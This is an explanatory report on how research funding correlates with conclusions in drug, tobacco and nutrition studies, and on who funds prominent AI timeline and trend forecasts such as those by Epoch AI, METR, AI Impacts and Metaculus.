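# Funding effects on research conclusions and their application to AI forecasting

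## What a funding effect is, and who pays for AI forecasts

Several clinical trials have directly compared Effexor and Prozac, antidepressants from rival drug makers. Effexor usually came out ahead in trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but not in trials funded by others.

A funding effect is a statistical association between who pays for research and what the research concludes, whatever its cause. Researchers have looked for funding effects in studies of drugs, tobacco, food and public policy, and have often found them. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) could have them too. Governments and companies now plan around estimates of when AI will match human abilities and how fast it is improving, and much of the money behind the best-known estimates comes from a few donors and from AI companies themselves. This report calls whoever pays for research the funder, or the sponsor if they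 commission the work or sell the product being studied.

### Association, bias and misconduct

An association between funders and findings does not show that the findings are wrong. Suppose a drug company pays for a large trial only after small early studies suggest that its drug beats a rival. The company's trials will then favor its drug more often than trials funded by others, even if all the results are correct.

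Bias is systematic error, a tendency to miss the truth in one direction, and more data does not correct it. A survey that reaches only people who joined a field because they expected it to succeed will lean optimistic whether it has fifty respondents or five thousand. Misconduct is something researchers do knowingly, such as inventing data or altering results. Bias can occur without it. A researcher can pick a defensible assumption in good faith, never discuss it with the funder, and still err in the direction the funder would like.

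A little notation keeps association and bias apart. Compare the studies that funder A paid for with those that funder B paid for. Write $\theta$ for the average true value of whatever each set of studies was measuring, and $b$ for the average error. Then:

$$\text{funding effect} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

In the example of the cautious drug company, the whole effect comes from the first bracket. The second bracket holds only the difference between two biases, so the funding effect can be zero even when the literature is biased, if both sets of studies err equally and in the same direction. When both groups forecast the same event, the first bracket is zero because the event has one true date. That should make forecasts easier to handle, but AI forecasters are often forecasting different events.

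Funding can affect a conclusion at several points in a project, even if the funder never tells anyone what to write. The funder chooses whom to pay, and if it picks people who already hold a certain view or use a certain method, the literature shifts even though nobody changes their mind. This is called selection. Agenda-setting is the funder's influence over which questions researchers ask and which quantities they measure. Funding can also affect the assumptions researchers have to make that their data cannot settle, such as what dose of the rival drug to test or how long a growth rate will last. Finally, researchers may soften or withhold a conclusion, without being asked, because of what they think the funder wants, which is called anticipation.

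### How people forecast AI

A timeline estimate is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often given as the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will have done so. A trend estimate measures how fast some quantity is changing, such as the computing power used to train AI systems or their scores on a standard test (a benchmark).

The level of ability in a timeline estimate is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work. Definitions vary a good deal. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while some surveys ask about machines that outperform people at every task. Other forecasters prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence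 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Their review, for the research organization RAND, covers the four main ways of making these forecasts. (Language models drafted most of its text, and the RAND team checked the claims and citations.)

Expert surveys are the most familiar kind of AI forecast. The surveyors ask AI researchers for a probability by a given year, or a year for a given probability, and report the median. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, the median respondent put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. When the 2023 respondents were asked about the full automation of labor instead, the median was 2116. Part of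 that 69-year gap is reasonable, since full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology after it is invented. But Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Whoever runs a survey has to choose both the wording and whom to ask.

Forecasting contests and markets take predictions from anyone and combine them. Once the outcome is known, a contest scores each forecaster and a market pays out. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Most of the judgment comes from the forecasters, but some comes from the people who write the questions. Their criteria have to be checkable, so they tend to describe something narrower than AGI as most people understand it, and therefore easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues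 think this probably makes the dates on such platforms earlier than those in surveys.

An explicit model breaks the question into parts and calculates a date. The best-known is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation is needed to train a system comparable to a human brain, projected how much computation developers could afford in each future year, and looked for when the second figure would exceed the first. The median was around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, for the same funder, adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The assumptions in these models are explicit, so other people can dispute them. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in such inputs can move Cotra's answer by decades. Davidson's results depend most on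 how quickly and how completely AI can take over research tasks, both of which are uncertain.

The remaining method is to measure a trend and extend it. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, tracks the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a "time horizon", which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that an AI system completes on its own with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

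This looks like the method with the least room for opinion, and the measuring part probably is. The extrapolating part is another matter. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a target $H_1$ after

$$t = d \,\log_2 (H_1/H_0)$$

months. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. Call it five, and take a forty-hour working week as the target. That is three doublings, so 21 months at the long-run pace, or August 2027. If one thinks the trend has sped up and doublings now take four months, the answer is November 2026. Both forecasts use the same measurement. The forecaster also had to decide that forty hours was the interesting threshold and that succeeding half the time was good enough, and has still said nothing about AGI until someone supplies a link between the two.

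We normally judge forecasters by their track records. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on hundreds of days, we can check whether it rained on about 70% of them. AGI would arrive only once, and most timeline estimates name years that are still ahead. Even its arrival would be limited evidence about a forecast such as "50% by 2047", which is compatible with AGI in 2035 or in 2070. In an analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions and could not tell the experts' forecasts apart from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. A good record on short-range questions is some evidence of skill, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to AGI timelines.

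Some AI forecasts can be tested soon, including trend forecasts for the next year and a few timeline estimates. For example, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, although testing this would require agreement on which systems count. Most other forecasts could be biased toward a funder's view for years without a series of errors to reveal it.

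### Who makes the estimates, and who pays

Coefficient Giving appears in this field more than any other funder. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and many of its grant records still use the old name. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving gave roughly 96% of that.

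The same funder supports much of the work on expert and crowd judgment. Coefficient Giving and other philanthropies fund the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting experiments and panels, according to the institute's *Advancing the science of forecasting*. The largest recent grant, made in February 2025 according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, covers methods for forecasting existential risks and the search for early warning signs. Open Philanthropy separately gave $1,071,000 over two years to set up the institute's panel of AI experts. It did not specifically fund the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters tried to change one another's minds, but later awarded it a $75,000 prize. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* called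 the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It sells forecasting services to organizations and also takes grants. Open Philanthropy explained in *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* that it hoped for better forecasts in areas relevant to its own work, including AI. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the record of a grant to AI Impacts specifically for an expert survey, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* records an earlier grant not tied to a project. As of about 2023, AI Impacts also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors as supporters.

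Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Its latest grant to Epoch AI, in October 2026, is the largest that Epoch AI lists.

The other recurring funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In the round described in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators estimated the value of giving each applicant more money, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator. The largest grant recommended on the published list was for the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. The project gets most of its money from SFF and one major individual donor.

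METR has a wider range of funders. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would use the money to test how well leading AI systems act as autonomous agents. It now also lists foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute as funders. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free usage of the companies' models, which its research depends on to some degree.

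Epoch AI receives grants and also reports engagements with OpenAI (which paid for its FrontierMath benchmark), Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, investment firms and government bodies. It looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners, and it holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

AI companies also make forecasts, mostly in their executives' essays and interviews. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He works for the company whose product he was forecasting, and its investors and customers provide the money.

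| Group | Known for | Main payers | Some dated sums | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Trends in computing power; benchmarks | Coefficient Giving; clients including AI companies | $22.7 million (October 2026) and $8.5 million (April 2025), both from Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
| METR | Time horizons of AI systems | Audacious Project, foundations, individuals | $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025), of which $428,000 was a pledge to match other donors | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
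| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panels and tournaments | Coefficient Giving | $10.08 million over three years (February 2025); $6.3 million over three years (December 2022) | Open Philanthropy; Schukraft |
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027*; timeline models | Survival and Flourishing Fund; one major donor | $2.035 million (2025), of which $500,000 was a matching pledge | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
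| AI Impacts | Surveys of AI researchers | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, private donors | $364,893 (June 2022); $345,000 for an expert survey (later) | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
| Metaculus | Public forecasting platform | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, clients | $2.75 million from Coefficient Giving (April 2024); $750,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) | Open Philanthropy; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
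| AI companies | Executives' predictions | Investors and customers | No separate sums | |

All six outside groups have taken money from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or both. This makes it hard to test for a funding effect, because doing so requires comparing forecasts paid for by different funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025, though Sarma and colleagues state that RAND's donors have no influence over its findings.

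## How large the sponsor effect is in drug, tobacco and nutrition research

Medical research lets us compare studies by who funded them, which is hard to do in AI forecasting. Drug companies pay for many trials, governments and universities pay for others, and the two groups often test the same treatments. Researchers have compared drug trials this way for decades, and have since done the same for tobacco and food studies.

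### Drugs and devices on average

The broadest measurement is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an international organization that assesses medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Company-sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of the company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies also reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

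Results are the numbers a study produces, and conclusions are what the authors write about them. The two agreed less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). So part of the sponsor effect seems to arise after the data are in, when the authors interpret them. This comparison draws on only six papers, though, and Cochrane rated the evidence as low quality for conclusions and moderate for efficacy results. The review found no clear difference in harmful side effects. The risk ratio was 1.37, but it came from four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

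These ratios describe how often a sponsor's product comes out well, not by how much. Nineteen of the papers looked at the size of treatment effects, but they reported it too differently for Lundh and colleagues to combine the results.

### Innocent explanations

A sponsor effect of this size could arise without anyone being biased. Like the cautious drug company described earlier, the sponsor may be testing drugs it expects to work. A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, so a company may be less willing than an academic group to test a drug that is unlikely to work.

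Companies may also run better trials, because they have money for more staff, closer monitoring and more careful record-keeping. If so, their results would be closer to the truth, and independent trials would underestimate how well the drugs work.

Cochrane could partly check this because many of its papers had graded the studies for quality. Company studies and other studies did about equally well at assigning patients to treatments, keeping track of them to the end, and reporting all the outcomes measured. But company studies reported satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, 1.25 times as often. Poor blinding usually makes a treatment look better than it is, because people who know they are getting the new drug tend to report improvement, so better blinding should have made the company results less favorable.

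Reviewers also have to judge whether each study is "favorable", and studies with different labels may have tested different things. A drug that easily beats a placebo may do worse than an effective competing drug. If companies mostly run placebo trials and universities mostly compare drugs with each other, the companies will get more favorable results even if every trial is accurate.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality checks cannot explain. They may well be right, but their pooled results could also reflect companies testing better drugs or comparing them with weaker alternatives. Ruling this out requires comparing industry-funded trials with other trials of the same drugs.

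### The same two drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics that had different funders. Psychiatric drugs suit this comparison because many of them treat the same condition, and different parties have repeatedly tested the same pairs of drugs. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, and in 1 of the 3 trials with other funding. All of these trials were double-blind and randomized, and they used the same standard outcomes.

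Three trials are too few to support a conclusion, so Oostrom combined many such pairs. She started from two large reviews that had searched for every double-blind trial of these drugs, and tracked down the original reports. Her first analysis covers 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients in a trial who get the same treatment). An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of its authors, or had certain other ties to it, such as an author's declared conflict of interest.

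In trials that compared the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo and involved the drug's maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials that did not involve the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsor effect for this comparison is the difference between the two advantages, or 14 points.

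Oostrom then estimated an average effect over all the pairs with a regression:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + X_{ij}\gamma + G_{d(i),p(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how much better arm $i$ of trial $j$ did than the placebo arm, or than the least effective arm if there was no placebo. $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. $X_{ij}$ adjusts for the rating scale and the period of publication, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the unexplained remainder.

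The important term, $G_{d(i),p(j)}$, gives each drug a separate baseline for each comparator. Effexor, for example, has one baseline against Prozac and another against a placebo. The sponsor effect, $\beta$, therefore depends only on cases in which the same drug was tested against the same comparator, sometimes with its maker's involvement and sometimes without.

The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The average arm beat its comparison by 0.35 standard deviations, so the sponsor effect is about half the average advantage in these trials. Sponsorship also raised the chance that a drug was the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%. It raised the chance of a statistically significant win by 10 points, from an average of 24%.

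Because the trials compare the same drugs, this design rules out the explanations that companies test better drugs or choose less effective drugs for comparison. Oostrom found that companies tend to do both, and a simple comparison of company trials with other trials would include these choices in the funding effect. In the notation used earlier, matching the drugs makes $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ equal, so the remaining difference is a difference in bias, provided that the trials are otherwise equivalent tests.

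Timing might make the trials differ. A drug often wins approval after doing unusually well in early trials, partly by luck, and then looks disappointing in later ones. Sponsored trials were about four years earlier on average. But when Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, the effect fell only to 0.14, and in trials published after approval it was 0.15.

One of Oostrom's comparisons makes it hard to believe that the sponsor effect arises because companies run better trials, a possibility the design does not by itself rule out. She looked separately at pairs of drugs for which every trial had industry funding, so the trials differed in which company paid. If company trials were simply more professional, both companies' drugs should benefit and the sponsor effect should disappear. Instead, it was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for pairs with at least one trial without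 industry sponsorship. The gap between the two estimates could be chance, but the effect is at least as large when rival companies face each other, as one would expect if each trial's results tend to favor the company that paid for it.

A company could also choose doses or patients that suit its drug. When Pfizer, the maker of the antidepressant Zoloft, backed a trial of the herbal remedy St. John's wort, the researchers reported that the remedy did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were too severely depressed, since even advocates of St. John's wort recommend it only for milder cases. Oostrom tested whether such choices explained the sponsor effect in general by adjusting for dose, trial length, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate, and the effect barely changed. She also predicted how well each drug should have done given the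 patients and doses in each trial, and found that sponsored arms had almost no predicted advantage.

I would not read this as proof that trial design is irrelevant, and the estimate is too imprecise to support that.

The central estimate is that design choices account for 4% of the sponsor effect, but the confidence interval reaches 45%. Published reports also leave out some features of a trial, such as how closely staff watched patients and how willing patients were to keep taking their pills.

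The effect drops to 0.10 standard deviations when trials are weighted by number of patients, which suggests that it is larger in small trials. For antipsychotics alone, it is 0.09 and not clearly different from zero. Psychiatric trials rely on an observer's rating of a patient's mood or behavior, which leaves more room for judgment than a blood test does. But it is hard to predict who will respond to a psychiatric drug, so a company may find it harder to design a trial in its own favor.

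### Trials that never reached a journal

Much of the effect seems to come from which trials get published. The reviews that Oostrom used had also found 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, a drug result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Among other arms, the increase was 3 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

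Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the analysis reduces the sponsor effect by 20%, but these are only the unpublished trials that somebody found. To estimate how many were missing, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials entered in a public registry between 2006 and 2010. Her sample had results for 23% of them.

Oostrom then estimated the effect of the missing trials in two ways. If each known unpublished trial stands for four such trials, the sponsor effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in the sample, published or not, is one of four that took place, and the missing ones all resemble the known unpublished trials, it falls by about 90%. The 90% figure is uncertain because it counts each unpublished trial 19 times, and trials that nobody can find may differ from those that eventually turned up. Oostrom calls it a back-of-the-envelope exercise. The 20% figure is much more reliable,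 but the true reduction is probably a good deal larger.

Researchers can study missing trials more directly if they have a complete list of trials. Companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants.

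In both periods the FDA judged about half of the trials to be positive, and journals reported nearly all of those as positive. Of the 37 older trials that were not positive, journals reported only 4 (11%) in line with the FDA's judgment. The rest were either unpublished or published with a more favorable result. For the newer drugs, journals reported 7 of the 15 non-positive trials (47%) in line with the FDA's judgment.

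Six of the remaining eight newer trials, including five of the drug vilazodone, were not published in journals. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, had each failed on their own. A single paper combined them and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant benefit. The abstract reported that benefit, while the separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results.

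Turner and colleagues also calculated how much this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. For the older drugs, the average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer ones it was 0.29 and 0.24. The gap therefore shrank from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. (These units are not the same as Oostrom's. Turner and colleagues measured against the spread among patients, and Oostrom against the spread among trial arms.)

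Turner's comparison confirms, with a near-complete record, that companies' unfavorable antidepressant trials often went unpublished. It does not measure a funding effect, because it includes no independent trials. The omissions bias the published record even if every trial in it was careful and honest, so a reader who checked the trials one at a time could find nothing wrong.

If missing trials are the main cause, the effect should shrink when trials become harder to hide. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom found a sponsor effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Among preregistered trials, the estimate was roughly zero, but these made up only 12% of the sample, and the difference from other trials was significant only at the 10% level.

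This fits the explanation, but registration was not the only change. A 2007 law required companies to report results, and people were becoming less tolerant of hidden trials at the same time. Most registered trials still had no public results. It seems reasonable to conclude that greater openness reduced the sponsor effect, but not that registration alone was responsible.

### Tobacco

In tobacco research the effect is much larger. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The reviewers had much the same published studies to draw on. Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, peer review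 status, topic and year, and found that industry ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

They reported this as an odds ratio of 88, which is easy to misread. Reviewers with industry ties were about seven times as likely as the others to call passive smoking harmless (94% against 13%), not 88 times as likely. An odds ratio compares odds, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds were 29 to 2 for reviewers with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the others. The first is about 94 times the second, and the adjustments bring this down to 88.

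Passive smoking is also a more useful case than most of the drug evidence because we know the answer. The US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes disease. A large European study later estimated that nonsmokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. An increase of that size is hard to detect in any one study, so reviewers had plenty of room to interpret the evidence differently. The funding effect here was clearly a bias, because it was the reviewers with industry ties who were mostly wrong.

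However, tobacco is a poor guide to what happens when a funder leaves researchers alone, because the industry deliberately controlled the research and the size of the effect reflects that control. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* draws on millions of internal documents released through lawsuits. Industry lawyers and executives helped choose which projects to fund, and most of the work had no independent scientific review. Law firms paid for some of it directly, including studies of whether genes, stress or poor diet might account for diseases that others blamed on smoking. At a 1988 meeting in London, the industry discussed a plan to organize scientists in every major region to "keep the controversy alive".

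A later tobacco debate may be a better comparison, since it is partly about values and the evidence is less settled. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction* (Hendlin, Vora and colleagues, 2019) examined 826 articles on whether smokers should switch to products such as e-cigarettes. Among articles with no industry support, 41% were in favor, compared with 72% of those with money from drug companies, 88% of those with tobacco money and 95% of those with e-cigarette money.

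About 60% of these articles were letters, commentaries and other pieces without new data, so the study mostly measures opinions. Hendlin and colleagues also did not adjust for where the authors worked, although 35% of American articles supported switching, compared with 65% of British ones. A company would also naturally fund scientists who already agreed with it, and we cannot tell from these figures whether that happened or the funding changed scientists' minds.

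### Food

Estimates of the sponsor effect in food research range from weak to very strong. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, studied 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had paid, and another classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. This guards against researchers reading an expected sponsor effect into the articles.

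The clearest difference was in experiments in which people (or samples of human tissue) received the drink. None of the 16 experiments funded entirely by industry reached an unfavorable conclusion, while 7 of the other 19 did (Katan, 2007, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*). Across all types of article, the odds of a favorable rather than an unfavorable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 46, so the data show an effect but leave its size very uncertain.

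Lesser and colleagues also noticed that every study funded entirely by industry concerned either the sponsor's own product or a competitor's, so there were no disinterested industry studies to compare with.

*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 studies and found a risk ratio of 1.31 for conclusions. The confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.72, so the result was not statistically significant. The estimate is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34 for drugs but less precise, so it is not evidence that food research has no sponsor effect. The review had much less evidence on results than on conclusions. Two reports found no link between sponsorship and statistical significance, while one found that industry-sponsored studies reported smaller harms from soft drinks.

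More recent work on meat finds bigger differences. *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez, 2025) reviewed 44 trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. About two-thirds of the trials had links to the meat industry. Of the independent trials, 73% found that red meat worsened these risk factors and 27% found no clear effect. Of the trials with industry links, 21% found an improvement and 79% found no clear effect.

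The results also varied with what people in the trials ate instead of red meat. Of the 23 trials that used another animal protein, such as chicken or fish, 16 found no clear difference, while 7 of the 10 that used plant protein found red meat worse. Both findings could be true. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest that industry-funded trials which use animal protein as the comparison may understate the benefit of eating less red meat. If so, part of the funding effect comes from $\theta_A - \theta_B$, because trials with different sponsors were measuring different things. A cleaner test would compare sponsors only among trials that used the same alternative, as Oostrom did with drugs.

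The largest of these studies has the same weakness. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified 500 studies of meat and health. Conclusions favored meat in 69% of the 78 studies with industry ties, 9% of the 323 without them, and 23% of the 99 whose ties were unclear. Conclusions were favorable in all 16 studies with an author from the industry or an allied organization.

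Teimouri and colleagues still found an odds ratio of 16 after adjusting for the type of study and a score of its quality, so poor methods are unlikely to explain the gap, at least as far as the score captures them. But they did not adjust for the kind of meat or the health outcome. The sample would include both a study of whether lean beef supplies enough iron and a study of whether bacon causes cancer. The beef industry would probably rather fund the first, so part of the gap may reflect which questions industry chooses to fund.

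The table shows the main comparisons on one scale. The risk ratios for passive smoking, harm reduction, soft drinks and all meat studies were calculated from the published percentages or counts.

| Research | Outcome counted | With industry money or ties | Without | Risk ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices | Favorable conclusion | Not pooled | Not pooled | 1.34 | Cochrane |
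| Reviews of passive smoking | "Not harmful" | 94% | 13% | 7.0 | Barnes and Bero |
| Tobacco harm reduction | Supports switching | 88% (tobacco money) | 41% | 2.1 | Hendlin and colleagues |
| Experiments on soft drinks, juice and milk | Not unfavorable | 100% | 63% | 1.6 | Lesser and colleagues; Katan |
| Nutrition, pooled | Favorable conclusion | Not pooled | Not pooled | 1.31 (not significant) | Chartres and colleagues |
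| Trials of red meat | Favorable or neutral | 100% | 27% | 3.75 | López-Moreno and colleagues |
| All studies of meat | Favorable conclusion | 69% | 9% | 8.0 | Teimouri and colleagues |

The ratios are less comparable than they look, because a risk ratio can be large only when few independent studies favor the industry. If 70% of independent drug studies are favorable, company studies can be favorable at most 1.43 times as often, which would mean all of them were. Where only 9% of independent studies are favorable, the ratio can reach about 11.

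The treatment of neutral findings matters just as much. López-Moreno and colleagues counted them together with favorable ones, and Teimouri and colleagues did not. Counting neutral conclusions as favorable in Teimouri's data changes the comparison to 96% against 36% and lowers the risk ratio from 8.0 to 2.7. Deciding which findings are neutral also takes judgment. Under the rules that Lesser and colleagues used, a study that finds no effect is favorable if readers expected harm and unfavorable if they expected a benefit, so a null result could be favorable for soft drinks but unfavorable for milk.

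## Choosing whom to fund

In psychiatric drug trials, much of the sponsor effect seems to come from results that were never published in journals. Funders can also shift a literature much earlier, when they decide which researchers to fund.

### The wrong measure of a heart drug

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case from cardiology. In the late 1970s, doctors believed that arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, set off most heart attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing arrhythmias might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the available drugs could make some arrhythmias worse. His group tested drugs by counting patient deaths, which is expensive and takes years. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, counted arrhythmias instead, which takes days or weeks.

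Drug companies looking for academic partners went to Morganroth and Winkle. The companies organized a conference on how the FDA should evaluate these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended but did not present. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Researchers who stayed enthusiastic kept their funding, published a lot, and went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA panels. During the 1980s, counting irregular heartbeats became the default method, even for researchers who took no company money.

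In 1989 a large randomized trial that counted deaths reported that the drugs were killing people. *Sensible Medicine*'s article *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* puts the harm at one death for every 29 patients treated. Because doctors had prescribed the drugs widely, they probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Company money does not seem to have changed Morganroth's mind. In 1978, before he worked with industry, he recommended much the same methods as he did in 1986. The companies hired him because of what he already thought. Several industry-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

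### Holman and Bruner's model

The money may have influenced these researchers in some way they did not notice, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which that cannot happen. In it, 20 researchers choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, so the drug does harm, but the researchers do not know this. The model then repeats the following steps.

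1. Each researcher uses whichever option they currently think is better. At first, each can run between 50 and 100 trials a round.
2. Each researcher measures success in their own way. The model draws each person's apparent success rates at random from around the true ones, with variance $\sigma^2$. Someone whose method shows 52% success with the drug and 50% without it will honestly report that the drug works.
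3. Researchers update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. The company finds researchers whose methods flatter the drug by more than some threshold (3 percentage points, for example) and pays each of them to run $F$ extra trials a round.
5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer who takes the empty place has random beliefs but learns a method from someone already there, and productive researchers train more newcomers.

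If $E_k$ is the number of trials that researcher $k$ runs in a round, the chance that the newcomer learns $k$'s method is

$$P(\text{learns from } k) = \frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n}$$

where the sum covers everyone the newcomer could learn from.

Suppose a company pays for 100 more trials by a researcher who runs 75 a round. Colleagues then see more than twice as much evidence from that researcher, and a newcomer is 2.3 times as likely to learn the researcher's method as that of an unfunded colleague who runs 75. Both effects favor the drug, although the researcher's beliefs and method have not changed.

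In the simulations, company funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the better option, and more money lowered the chance further. When everyone used the same unbiased method ($\sigma^2 = 0$), the money made no difference, because the company had nobody to single out. Even without a company, moderate variation in method often led the whole community to give the harmful drug.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supports any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. This independent money made things worse, because the company's grants had pushed its favored researchers over the threshold, so both funders supported them. The public funder helped only when it ignored the trials that the company had paid for. Something similar could happen in AI forecasting even without a company, because a group that one donor has paid to publish a great deal will look like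 a strong applicant to the next donor.

The simulations show that selection can mislead honest researchers, but not how often it does. Researchers in the model never find out that their method is bad, whereas cardiologists did after about a decade. Real fields may have other protections too. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules limit this kind of selection by narrowing the range of methods companies can choose from.

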